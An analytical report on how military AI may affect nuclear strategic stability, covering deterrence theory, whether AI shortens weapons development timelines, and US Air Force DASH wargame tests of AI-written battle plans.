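# How AI affects strategic stability: faster weapons development and planning, better modelling, and states' sense of vulnerability

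## What strategic stability is and how AI could affect it

Strategic stability is the condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have little incentive to strike each other first or to build up their forces for advantage. American analysts developed the idea in the 1950s, once they saw that a nuclear arsenal could invite an attack as well as deter one. Militaries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret intelligence, write plans and find targets, and they hope to use it to develop weapons faster. Each of these uses could change what a rival fears, or how long a leader has to think before responding to a warning. Specialists disagree about whether AI will undermine deterrence or only speed up a contest that nuclear powers have lived with for decades.

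### Where the idea came from

Two books from 1946 already contain most of the idea of strategic stability, as the defence analyst Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Bernard Brodie, who edited *The Absolute Weapon*, saw the atomic bomb as a threat to cities and relied on the ability to retaliate in kind to prevent its use. William Borden, in *There Will Be No Time*, expected each side to attack the other's bases first, and thought a carefully prepared surprise attack on the enemy's atomic forces could be decisive. Analysts now call an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them a disarming strike. The ability to retaliate that Brodie relied on became second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage after absorbing a nuclear attack.

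The US government took about a decade to notice that it might lack this remedy. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to turn these ideas into theory, recalls in his foreword to the same volume that a government panel, the Gaither Committee, concluded in 1957 that American retaliatory forces could not be relied on to survive a surprise attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter then described the balance of terror as "delicate". Its opposite, "stable", came from elementary physics, where a stable equilibrium is one that recovers after a disturbance.

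A hypothetical example shows why it matters so much that weapons can survive a first strike. Suppose a leader expects 100 units of damage if the rival strikes first. If he strikes first and the rival's surviving weapons would inflict 90 in return, attacking makes sense only if he is more than 90 per cent sure that the rival is about to attack anyway. If the surviving weapons would inflict only 10, he needs to be only more than 10 per cent sure. The rival can make the same calculation, knows that the leader can too, and becomes more nervous as a result. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

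A state can therefore gain from its enemy's safety. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building invulnerable retaliatory forces, some senators asked why he would not prefer a vulnerable enemy. He answered that the Soviets could not consider attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable.

### Narrow and broad meanings

Not everyone uses the term this way. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, lists three senses distinguished by Edward Warner, a US arms-control negotiator. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. The second is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a world or region in which states live in harmony. If two nuclear powers fought a border war but neither could destroy the other's arsenal,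 their relationship would be stable in the narrowest sense but not in the second.

The narrow sense is more useful for judging a technology, so this report uses it. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, still takes it as the baseline, though governments have long used the term in different ways. Acton found that Russian officials extended it to imbalances in conventional forces, and that Chinese writers doubted it fitted China's unequal relationship with the United States. An American who calls a new system harmless to strategic stability may therefore not reassure anyone in Moscow or Beijing.

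Strategic stability in the narrow sense has two parts: crisis stability, the absence of pressure to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to expand or change forces for fear of falling behind. Acton regards them as the same phenomenon on different timescales and defines them together. In his definition, a deterrence relationship is stable if neither side has, or perceives, an incentive to change its force posture out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Because perceived incentives count, even a fear with no technical basis can undermine stability if it leads a state to change its force posture.

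States that feel vulnerable to attack have responded at different speeds. In October 1969, at the height of a border crisis with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In early 1962, Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and Acton counts that discovery among the causes of his decision to send missiles to Cuba. Sending them took months, while building a new class of missile takes years.

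Critics, including Wohlstetter himself, objected that states go to war over politics, which a theory about missile silos ignores. Acton agrees that politics causes wars, but replies that stability theory makes a narrower claim. If relations have broken down for some other reason, fear that the other side is about to use nuclear weapons should not push a state into using its own. He also concedes that the old models concentrated on all-out first strikes, although a frightened state is more likely to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down.

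### Attacking early, and why bargains fail

A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the enemy is about to strike. It makes a preventive attack to avoid facing a stronger rival later, even if the rival has no plan to attack. The distinction matters for AI because a false alarm could provoke a pre-emptive attack within minutes, while a rival's lead in AI research might tempt a state towards a preventive attack over years.

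Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put at the centre of the subject the question of why rational leaders fight. War is costly, so some settlement should always leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose one state has a 60 per cent chance of winning the whole of a disputed territory, and war would cost each side a tenth of the territory's value. The stronger state can expect 50 per cent of that value from fighting and the weaker state 30 per cent, so both would do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 per cent.

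One explanation for war is the information problem: leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff (Powell 2006). The two sides can therefore disagree about who would win, and each may demand too much.

The commitment problem, by contrast, can arise even when everyone knows the facts. A state that is gaining power can promise not to exploit the strength it will have in ten years, but no authority exists to hold it to that promise. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still can. Fearon attributes preventive war to this inability to commit, not to the growth of power as such.

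An essay on the online forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both problems to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every kind of thinking, and rates the commitment problem as the greater danger. (The essay calls the resulting war "pre-emptive"; in the terms above it would be preventive.)

### Three clocks

People who warn about AI and nuclear weapons often refer to "compressed timelines", a phrase that conflates three different periods. The development cycle is the years from the idea for a weapon to its deployment. The planning cycle is the hours or days from a military task to an approved plan. Decision time is the minutes or hours that leaders have to judge a warning and choose a response. A shorter development cycle mainly affects arms-race stability, because it lets a rival fall behind faster. Decision time affects crisis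 stability. The planning cycle doesn't fit neatly under either kind of stability, and the effect of shortening it depends on who gets the time saved.

If software lets a headquarters write a strike plan in ten minutes instead of ten hours, the president has more time to decide, unless the enemy has the same software or the president feels obliged to use the plan because it is ready. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, expects the pressure to act quickly to outweigh the time saved. In his "2030 Flash War" scenario, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese autonomous vessel, command software on both sides recommends one countermeasure after another, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. Johnson presents the scenario as fiction. It illustrates how faster planning on each side could interact, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

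At a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington in February 2026, one panellist defended delay in responding because it gives diplomats and other human channels a chance to work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which records the discussion, lists preserving restraint as a policy objective in itself. That objective is sensible when states are deciding how to respond, but it has no obvious bearing on how quickly engineers should design a missile.

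### Three channels, each of which can run either way

AI could reach strategic stability through time, through modelling and through perceived vulnerability.

AI could dangerously shorten the time leaders have to decide whether an attack is real. If State A adopts AI that finds targets and drafts attack plans faster, State B's commanders may conclude that a strike could come with less notice. They may then keep more missiles ready and move towards launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. B's leaders would have only minutes to judge an alarm, and a false alarm would be more likely to end in a launch.

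The same technology has the opposite effect when it is used for early warning. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers spend ten of them working out what the sensors have detected, software that does the job in three gives the leader seven more minutes to decide. In a paper for the February meeting, Austin Long, a nuclear scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that AI could speed up American early warning by combining infrared and radar readings with records of past launches. He calls the added risk of a false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk in the present semi-automated system, but he offers no test results, so this is an informed guess.

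Modelling covers any attempt to calculate a rival's strength, intentions or staying power, whether military or economic. The danger is that a model could indicate with high confidence, but wrongly, that a rival is weaker than it looks or is preparing to attack. Officials might accept the result because they cannot see how the model reached it and have little time to check. Leaders could then refuse a bargain they should have taken, or strike first to prevent an attack that nobody had planned.

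A better model can instead correct a false fear. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union 25, yet American officials warned in assessments from that period that the Soviet Union was gaining an opportunity for aggression. The fear had some basis, since Soviet conventional forces were far larger, but a more accurate view of the whole military balance might have eased it.

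Even when modelling works, it may reduce the information problem without eliminating it. A state that wants to look strong will plant false evidence to mislead its rival's models. A rival also won't readily believe a government that says its calculations predict victory, because a bluffing government would say the same. The commitment problem may get worse, because an accurate forecast that a rival will be too strong to defeat in ten years strengthens the case for attacking it now.

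Perceived vulnerability is a state's belief that a rival could defeat its forces, damage its economy or steal its secrets. The belief can arise even if the rival's technology doesn't work. If state B comes to believe that state A's AI can track its mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire missiles, and survive by moving and hiding), B may build more missiles or, in a crisis, fire the ones it has before it loses them. A may then interpret the build-up, or an alert of B's forces, as preparation to attack. Whether AI could find enough of the launchers depends on the sensors and the size of the area to be searched, but B's leaders may never see those calculations.

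By contrast, leaders who are sure that their forces would survive an attack can wait out an ambiguous warning, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz expects them to feel less need to automate their nuclear forces. This follows McNamara's point. It also means that a state with a real technical lead may do best to keep quiet about it or to let its rival see the lead's limits.

### Old dangers or new ones

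In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue that AI in non-nuclear military systems can raise nuclear risk by itself. The paper sets aside AI in nuclear command systems and in the vehicles that deliver warheads. Much of the public debate is about whether a machine might launch nuclear weapons.

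Their argument depends on entanglement, the sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites are used to detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted cyberattack on such a satellite, meant to win a conventional battle, could therefore look to the victim like the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

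Chernavskikh and Palayer trace the risk to two uses of AI. The first is decision-support software, which organises information, predicts events or recommends how to carry out a military task. They worry about automation bias, where people accept a machine's output without scrutiny, and they doubt that a system able to predict where a ballistic missile will land can also infer an adversary's intentions. Requiring a human to approve each decision would not solve this if the information the human sees is already wrong. The second use is autonomy in conventional weapons and sensors that can threaten nuclear forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead to a nuclear response. The paper does not separate AI's contribution to those strikes from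 what cheap drones would have achieved without it.

The effects also vary by country. Russia and the United States keep missiles that can launch within minutes, so losing decision time would hurt them most. China and India typically store warheads apart from launchers, which slows any response. SIPRI's researchers expect the key second-strike forces of technologically advanced states to stay survivable in the near term, a less worried view than their summary suggests. They see more danger for small arsenals such as those of North Korea and Pakistan. They leave open whether AI creates new risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation.

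Iskander Rehman expects AI to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without eliminating it, as he writes in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, a November 2025 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. States have always competed to find each other's nuclear forces and hide their own, and AI also helps the side that hides, through decoys, fake imagery or underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. He points to Ukraine, where both armies field large numbers of decoys that copy the heat and radar signatures of real equipment. He says widespread deception could feed an arms race but might also make states less inclined to strike first, because no attacker could be sure it had found all of its opponent's nuclear forces.

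Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is much more pessimistic. He thinks the next 15 years will be intrinsically more dangerous, largely because AI can combine many sources of data to track mobile targets that used to escape. He compares this to the phone apps American car insurers use to monitor their customers' driving. The example illustrates data fusion well but is a poor guide to tracking missiles, because drivers install the app in return for a discount, while missile crews try hard to avoid being tracked. Bracken also says that no advantage in technological competition lasts very long.

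That concession brings his view closer to Rehman's than their tones suggest. Both expect countermeasures to follow new measures, but they disagree about how dangerous the gaps before they arrive are. Rehman's optimism is less convincing here, because he also thinks that a decisive lead may be hard to assess while it lasts. A countermeasure that arrives two years after a crisis does not help during it, and a working countermeasure that frightened leaders do not trust does not reduce the pressure to fire early.

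General arguments cannot settle this question, so it makes sense to examine particular uses of AI, along with older episodes in which computers and forecasts were used in similar ways, and ask four questions about each. The first is whether AI or the earlier tool changed the development cycle, the planning cycle, decision time, a model's accuracy, or only someone's opinion of these. The second is how large the change was and against what baseline, since halving the time for a step that nobody was waiting on changes very little. The third is who noticed, because rivals react to the capabilities they believe exist, whether or not they do. The fourth is how those who noticed responded. Alarmed leaders alter the balance if they add missiles, raise an alert or change their launch rules, but they may steady it if they call the rival instead.

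## How far AI shortens the development of weapons

The development cycle is the longest of the three periods that AI might shorten. A government that orders a submarine or a missile today may keep it in service until the 2080s, so planners must estimate what science will make possible for an enemy over that time. They usually assume that science will advance at about the pace they are used to. If AI made research much faster, a new weapon could be obsolete before it left the factory, and rivals would have a new reason to expand or change their forces.

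### Two clocks

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, say that American defence planning has relied on keeping the pace of weapons development in step with the pace of science, which determines what an adversary could build. Writing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, they expect AI to put the two out of step. Three months later Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) took the argument further in *AI and International Security*, written for OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in AI seeming important. The OpenAI paper is nevertheless more cautious about how much anyone knows.

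They illustrate the problem with the Columbia class, twelve submarines that will carry American nuclear missiles and that survive by being hard to find. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would be where it would otherwise have been in 2130 by 2040. The Navy expects the class to serve through 2084, according to the Government Accountability Office's annual report to Congress, *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). So before the last boat went on its first patrol, submarine detection would be nearly fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when the boat retired.

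The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the factor of ten, which the authors assume for illustration. They also apply it to the whole field, including the work of building sensors and testing them at sea. If half the work still ran at the old speed, a tenfold gain on the other half would less than double the overall pace, and by 2040 the field would reach the point once expected in 2048. To pass the 2084 mark by 2040, AI would have to speed up more than 90 per cent of the work tenfold.

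Pruet and colleagues say the example is not purely speculative, since researchers are using generative AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. As of February 2026 nobody had confirmed a breakthrough, and even with a better material, the physical obstacles to detecting a submarine across an ocean would remain.

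### Three extrapolations

Generous and colleagues support their claim by imagining an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who had to predict when three scientific advances would happen, based on the rate of progress at the time. The analyst would have been wrong by decades about all three.

AI has improved predictions of how proteins fold, which matter for defence against biological weapons. Researchers have tested prediction methods since 1994 in a recurring competition called CASP. On the most complex proteins, accuracy rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to about 32 per cent in 2016, or 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, researchers would not have matched AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program whose predicted structures are nearly indistinguishable from experimental ones, until the 2070s.

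That estimate, however, assumes that accuracy would have kept rising in a straight line. Accuracy had multiplied by 2.3 in 22 years, and if it had kept growing at the same proportional rate, it would have reached AlphaFold's level in about 2040. AlphaFold would still have arrived about two decades early, but that is more than 30 years less than the straight-line estimate.

Protein folding also suited deep learning unusually well. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the history of deep learning that it will solve any problem for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. AlphaFold had a clear measure of success and a public archive of structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, whereas the designer of a new kind of missile has no comparable archive to learn from.

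FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts weather, runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, according to its developers. If computing speed doubles every 18 months, hardware improvements alone would take about 15.5 doublings, or a little over 23 years, to provide the same speedup. Starting from 2022, that would be 2045. Generous and colleagues chose weather because it resembles the complex physics simulations used to develop modern conventional and nuclear weapons. They think 2045 is, if anything, too early, since conventional physics codes struggle to make full use of the newest machines.

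A 45,000-fold speedup would cut a ten-hour calculation to 0.8 seconds, which matters a great deal to anyone who runs the same kind of simulation thousands of times. But FourCastNet learned from decades of past weather, which conventional models had helped to reconstruct, whereas weapons engineers often want to simulate something that nobody has built. If a design differs from everything in the training data, they have to run the slow calculation or a physical test to check the fast answer. The speedup also doesn't include the days an engineer spends preparing the inputs and arguing about the results.

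Of the three examples, the one from materials science has the largest figure and is the weakest. An AI system identified nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. Older methods found about 2,500 a year, so they would have needed 160 years to find as many. Generous and colleagues connect this to hypersonic missiles, tank armour and stealth coatings. However, the compounds are only predicted to be stable, and nobody has made samples of the great majority. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Even if every prediction were correct, a laboratory that made and tested ten compounds a day would need about 110 years to get through them, and further tests would be needed to find which ones could withstand conditions on the nose of a missile.

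All three cases are successes that the authors picked with hindsight. A fair test would also list the fields in which an analyst from 2015 would have been about right, but they list none. They do call AI's effect on science uneven, and they know of no AI breakthrough so far that could undermine American military superiority. Their examples show that past rates of progress can mislead planners by decades in a particular field. That is a good reason to distrust a 50-year forecast, but it isn't evidence that weapons will arrive sooner.

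Their argument is stronger for problems whose answers are easy to check. They imagine half a dozen mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, looking for a faster way to factor large numbers in order to break widely used codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. The authors estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms within minutes for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, the team's annual pay would buy 4.8 million attempts, so the agents would be worth running even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

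More attempts don't improve the odds of success if they all share the same blind spot. An intelligence agency could use a new attack on encryption within days because it needs no factory. It is harder to accept that designing shaped charges and identifying undersea vehicles belong in the same class of problem as breaking encryption, because checking the results means firing a charge or finding a submarine.

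### What faster design would save

Computer engineers estimate the effect of a partial speed-up with a rule that Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for programs running on several processors. If a fraction *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster.

In a hypothetical 12-year weapon programme with three years of design, AI that made design ten times faster would cut that stage to about four months. The whole programme would still take 9.3 years, making it about 1.3 times faster. Even instantaneous design would only reduce the total to nine years, whereas cutting every stage by a third would reduce it to eight.

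Twelve years is a realistic estimate of how long a major US weapon takes to reach initial capability, the point at which some units have it and can use and maintain it. In GAO's 2026 assessment of the country's costliest weapons, the 43 major programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months from their start. Another 17 that have not yet reached it are expected to take 149 months on average. The auditors think the true figure will be higher, since several programmes in serious trouble do not yet have a new date.

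Amdahl's law can understate what AI would do, because it assumes that the list of tasks stays the same. Design mistakes often surface years later, during testing, so better designs could shorten testing even if AI were used only in design. Good simulation might also let engineers skip some physical tests. The US Army already uses data from two new air-defence radars on Guam to run simulations before it tests on a range. GAO has found that programmes run late when they start with immature technology. Of 40 programmes on a fast-track route that should take five years, 18 started that way. The F-15EX fighter began on the same route with proven technology and reached full-rate production within five years. If AI helped laboratories to mature a technology before a programme began, it could save more time than it would in design.

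How much it could save depends on what programmes spend their time waiting for.

### Where the years go

The programme to build Sentinel, the missile that will replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III in American silos, began in September 2016 and entered full development in September 2020, according to GAO. At that point the Air Force hoped for a first flight in 2023 and an initial capability in 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM to Have First Launch in 2027*. In January 2024 the programme's cost rose enough that the law required a formal review. The estimate is now about $141 billion, and by 2025 GAO expected no flight before March 2028.

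In February 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* gave a more optimistic schedule, with the programme's restructuring finished by the end of the year and initial capability reached in the early 2030s. Officials said the missile could fly in 2027. When reporters pointed to the auditors' later date, the service replied that it had made tremendous progress since the auditors' work (Stars and Stripes, 2026). Part of the improvement comes from a change in what counts as "first flight", according to GAO's July assessment. Under the old plan, it meant a launch from a silo, but the first five missiles will now launch from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, and the first silo launch will come in the third quarter of fiscal year 2030. The pad launches will teach engineers something about the missile sooner, but the first silo launch is about two years later than previously planned,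 so the earlier date of first flight doesn't show that development has sped up.

The missile is the most mature part of the project. The silos and launch centres still lack finished designs, and the Air Force has to replace more than 600 Minuteman III facilities across five states while keeping the existing missiles ready to fire. GAO says Air Force leaders regard this as the most complex infrastructure project in the service's history. AI might help engineers design the silos, but contractors would still have to build them.

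Columbia has a different bottleneck, in the shipyard. The lead submarine is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery date, and the programme currently estimates delivery in March 2029. The shipbuilders have moved its main components to a yard in Groton, Connecticut, that had spare workers, and they hope to gain more than a year. GAO warns that the plan may force them to do jobs out of order, which can cause long delays because workers have less room to move as the hull fills with equipment. Software could probably find a better order for the work, which might save a useful few months, but it can't add space inside the hull.

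Testing has delayed the Long Range Standoff weapon, a nuclear cruise missile for American bombers. The date for its initial capability slipped by four months, largely because the ageing aircraft that support its test flights were often unavailable. The programme had flown nine tests when the auditors reviewed it and had 27 more to fly before operational testing begins in September 2027. Separately, Air Force leaders extended production by a year to save money in the short term.

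Legal disputes can take more time than engineering. The US Navy spent almost four years resolving bidders' protests over the contract for a radar-jamming pod for its aircraft, then cancelled the original contract and awarded a new one. By then it had moved some of the money elsewhere, and the programme now expects delays of up to a decade unless it gets more funding.

Nuclear warheads are also slow to develop. Even a modest modification typically takes about ten years, according to Generous and colleagues, whose laboratory does this work. They want the weapons laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility for AI agents, and reorganise their work around it. They expect this to strain staff and budgets. Their evidence that AI speeds up work comes from open science, and they give no before-and-after timings for a warhead or a missile.

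These examples all come from one country in peacetime. A government that accepts more risk in testing, or bars losing bidders from suing, would keep more of any time that AI saved. Generous and colleagues believe that China's AI companies already work closely with its armed forces, while the American laboratories lack the computers and the procurement rules to use the best models widely. Cheap drones also avoid most of these delays because they need neither nuclear certification nor silos. AI should therefore shorten development most for small, software-heavy weapons and least for the missiles and submarines on which second-strike capability depends.

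### More research and more code

AI could still shorten weapons development considerably if it increased the output of research and software so much that the slow stages became worth reorganising. Pruet and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the case for a substantial effect on research was getting stronger with each day's results, but that there were "very few measurements" of the effect and no sound way to project it.

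The optimists they cite expect large gains once AI can combine findings from fields that rarely meet, continuously recheck published results and link the proposing of hypotheses to automated experiments. Some evidence supports the point about separate fields. Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, whose work Generous and colleagues describe, found that important materials discoveries came more than 50 per cent slower on average when the researchers who held the necessary ideas were separated by several human contacts. A model with access to all the relevant papers would not depend on those contacts. Microsoft's chief executive has gone much further, setting a goal of compressing the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. This is the same factor of ten as in the submarine example, and it is also an assumption about the future.

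Sceptics point out that science has become less productive for the effort put in, even as the number of papers has grown, so a tool that produces more papers may not help. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that AI could slow a field down if it makes good predictions from a wrong theory, because researchers then have less reason to look for a better one. This worry seems less pressing for weapons, because an engineer can use an accurate prediction without understanding why it works, at least until the design moves outside the range where the prediction held.

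Writing code faster would do little to speed up Sentinel, even though software is where AI should help most, since models write code well and software needs no physical construction. Only about 18 per cent of Sentinel's software exists, and the total has hardly changed since late 2024, because the team stopped to work out what the software must do. The programme also has more code to put through nuclear certification than it had projected. If an AI wrote the missing 82 per cent in a week, certifiers would have more code to review, and the requirements it was written to might still change. AI would help more if it could draft requirements or produce proofs of correctness that certifiers would accept.

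The cruise missile's developers had delivered 12 of 14 planned software releases by the time of GAO's review, but nuclear certification remained a risk that they hoped to resolve by November 2026. The Air Force also spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on software to control its GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. GAO had warned in 2019 that the developers were not taking users' feedback into account.

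Hardware can also pile up unused. The US Army bought almost 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in a seven-year programme and will issue none of them, because soldiers found them uncomfortable and no better than the equipment they had. If AI had doubled the speed of production, the Army would have received the headsets sooner but still would not have issued them.

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that he thinks the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it. He compared the present situation to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. That describes 2026 fairly well, but these institutional limits could change faster than a shipyard can, because a government can rewrite a certification rule by decree.

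### Reacting before the speed-up comes

The two-clocks argument makes some dangers look closer than they are, because it compares the speed of science in one country with the speed of procurement in another. A rival that discovers how to find submarines still has to build and deploy the sensors, which takes as long as its own engineers, shipyards and budgets require. The comparison is fairer for code-breaking and cyberattacks, where a discovery needs little further work to become a weapon. A state could find a weakness in months and exploit it against missiles or communications that the victim needs ten years to replace.

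Slow procurement also gives states a reason to act on a forecast. Suppose state A thinks state B's AI might produce a way to defeat A's submarines by 2040. If A starts work on a replacement in 2026 and takes the American average of 12 years, it will have the replacement in 2038, but if it waits for proof until 2034, the replacement will not arrive until 2046. A's planners could decide to start early even if they think the breakthrough is unlikely, as long as they think getting the replacement eight years later would be worse than wasting the money.

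Generous and colleagues doubt that the United States could modify its present forces quickly enough, so they suggest preparing a wide variety of ways to strike back, including options that the country has developed but chosen not to deploy. Any one discovery would then be unlikely to defeat them all. They acknowledge the obvious risk of an arms race. A rival that saw new American strike weapons could not tell whether they were meant for retaliation or for a disarming strike.

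Secrecy makes it harder to wait for evidence. Satellites can detect a nuclear test or a new shipyard, but a discovery inside a data centre may leave no trace visible to rivals. Generous and colleagues warn against taking comfort from the absence of announced breakthroughs, since any country that had one would hide it. That precaution is reasonable, but a planner who adopts it can no longer treat a lack of announcements as evidence that the danger is small.

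Pruet and colleagues suggest that the expected pace of a rival's gains matters as much as the size of its advantage. A state has less reason to do anything drastic if it believes it will have time to respond, but it may start to consider a preventive attack if it expects the rival to take an abrupt and decisive lead. They think uncertainty has mostly led to inaction so far, because costly changes seem premature when scientists disagree so widely. They call this a possible "period of false stability".

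It may not last if planners start to fill the gaps with guesses. Generous and colleagues think it reasonable to suppose that adversaries already use AI agents on large supercomputers, or soon will, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology every week. They offer no evidence for the figure. The passage is part of a proposal, which Chinese officials can also read, to build a comparable machine for the American weapons laboratories.

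## US Air Force tests of AI-written strike plans

The speed of planning is easier to measure than the speed of weapons development, because an air force can time people doing the same kind of task with and without software. The US Air Force did this three times in 2025, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Crews or their software worked much faster each time, but officials have given very different figures for the gain, and some have sounded more positive than others about the quality of the plans.

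### How the experiments worked

Each experiment lasts two weeks and takes place in an unclassified office in Las Vegas, which makes it easier for companies and foreign allies to join. The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign targets during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, the managers first work through a simulated battle with the tools they use at their home bases, which provides a baseline for comparison. Programmers watch them, write software to help them, and revise it as the managers try it out.

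Each DASH covers one of the 52 decisions into which an Air Force model divides command and control. In the first, in April 2025, crews had to identify which actions were possible and permissible against a given object. In an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, Henley (2025) reported that the average decision time fell seven-fold with the software, which made about as many errors as people. The crews had already worked through a similar scenario before they got the software, so practice may explain some of the gain.

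### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one team of Air Force programmers built tools for this task. The options included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber capabilities. One battle manager said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

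Major General Robert Claude, who helps to lead the programme, told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the software's speed advantage at a factor of 400, which is the ratio of the staff's 320 seconds per plan to the software's 0.8. But a commander carries out only one plan, so the wait for a set of options matters more than the time spent on each. That wait fell by a factor of about 120.

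Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave a much lower figure in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, saying the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". Neither officer explained the difference. They may have been describing different tools, or Ohlund's figure may include the time people spent using the software.

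Claude also said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. Days earlier, the official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), had put the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true, because people also write plans that would fail. In one case, about 70 per cent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 per cent.

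Even if the software were as accurate as the staff, it would make more work for whoever checks the plans, because it produces more of them. If both were 70 per cent accurate, three of the software's ten plans would fail, compared with about one of the staff's three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The tools ranked their suggestions, so nobody had to read them all, but a program that doesn't account for clouds may well rank the wrong weapon first.

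Suppose an officer needs one minute to check a plan. If he checks every plan, the software's ten take just over ten minutes in total and the staff's three take 19, so the software is less than twice as fast. If he checks only the top-ranked plan, the software takes 68 seconds and the staff 17 minutes, so the software is 15 times as fast. That is close to Ohlund's figure, perhaps by coincidence. In both cases, checking accounts for far more of the software's total than the eight seconds it takes to produce the plans.

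### Why people scored 48 per cent

The tasks in DASH-3, held in September 2025, were harder. American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems such as planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft whose home base had been damaged, or protecting a disabled Navy ship. The software had to produce a sequence of actions that accounted for fuel, timing, routes and supporting forces.

According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to produce options, and only 48 per cent of those were viable and tactically valid. The best software reached 97 per cent. Ohlund said the systems could produce a plan in under a minute, but also that they were "up to 90%" faster than traditional methods, which would mean nearly two minutes per plan. Both figures suggest that the software is closer to 10 or 20 times faster than to 400.

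This is the most impressive result of the series, since the software was both faster and more accurate. However, the comparison favoured the software, because it set the best of the systems that seven teams built, at 97 per cent, against people in general, at 48 per cent. If seven equally good tools each had an 80 per cent chance of writing a valid plan and were each scored on 20 plans, luck alone would raise the best score to about 91 per cent on average. That effect is too small to explain the 49-point gap, but it makes the other tools' scores relevant, and Henley does not give them.

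Ohlund listed other limits in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people beyond their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One junior airman had only two years' training. The human participants also worked with unclassified approximations of the performance data they were used to. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure.

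The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its program could use them. The minute presumably doesn't include that work. In a real crisis, the documents might arrive in a different format an hour before anyone needed the plan.

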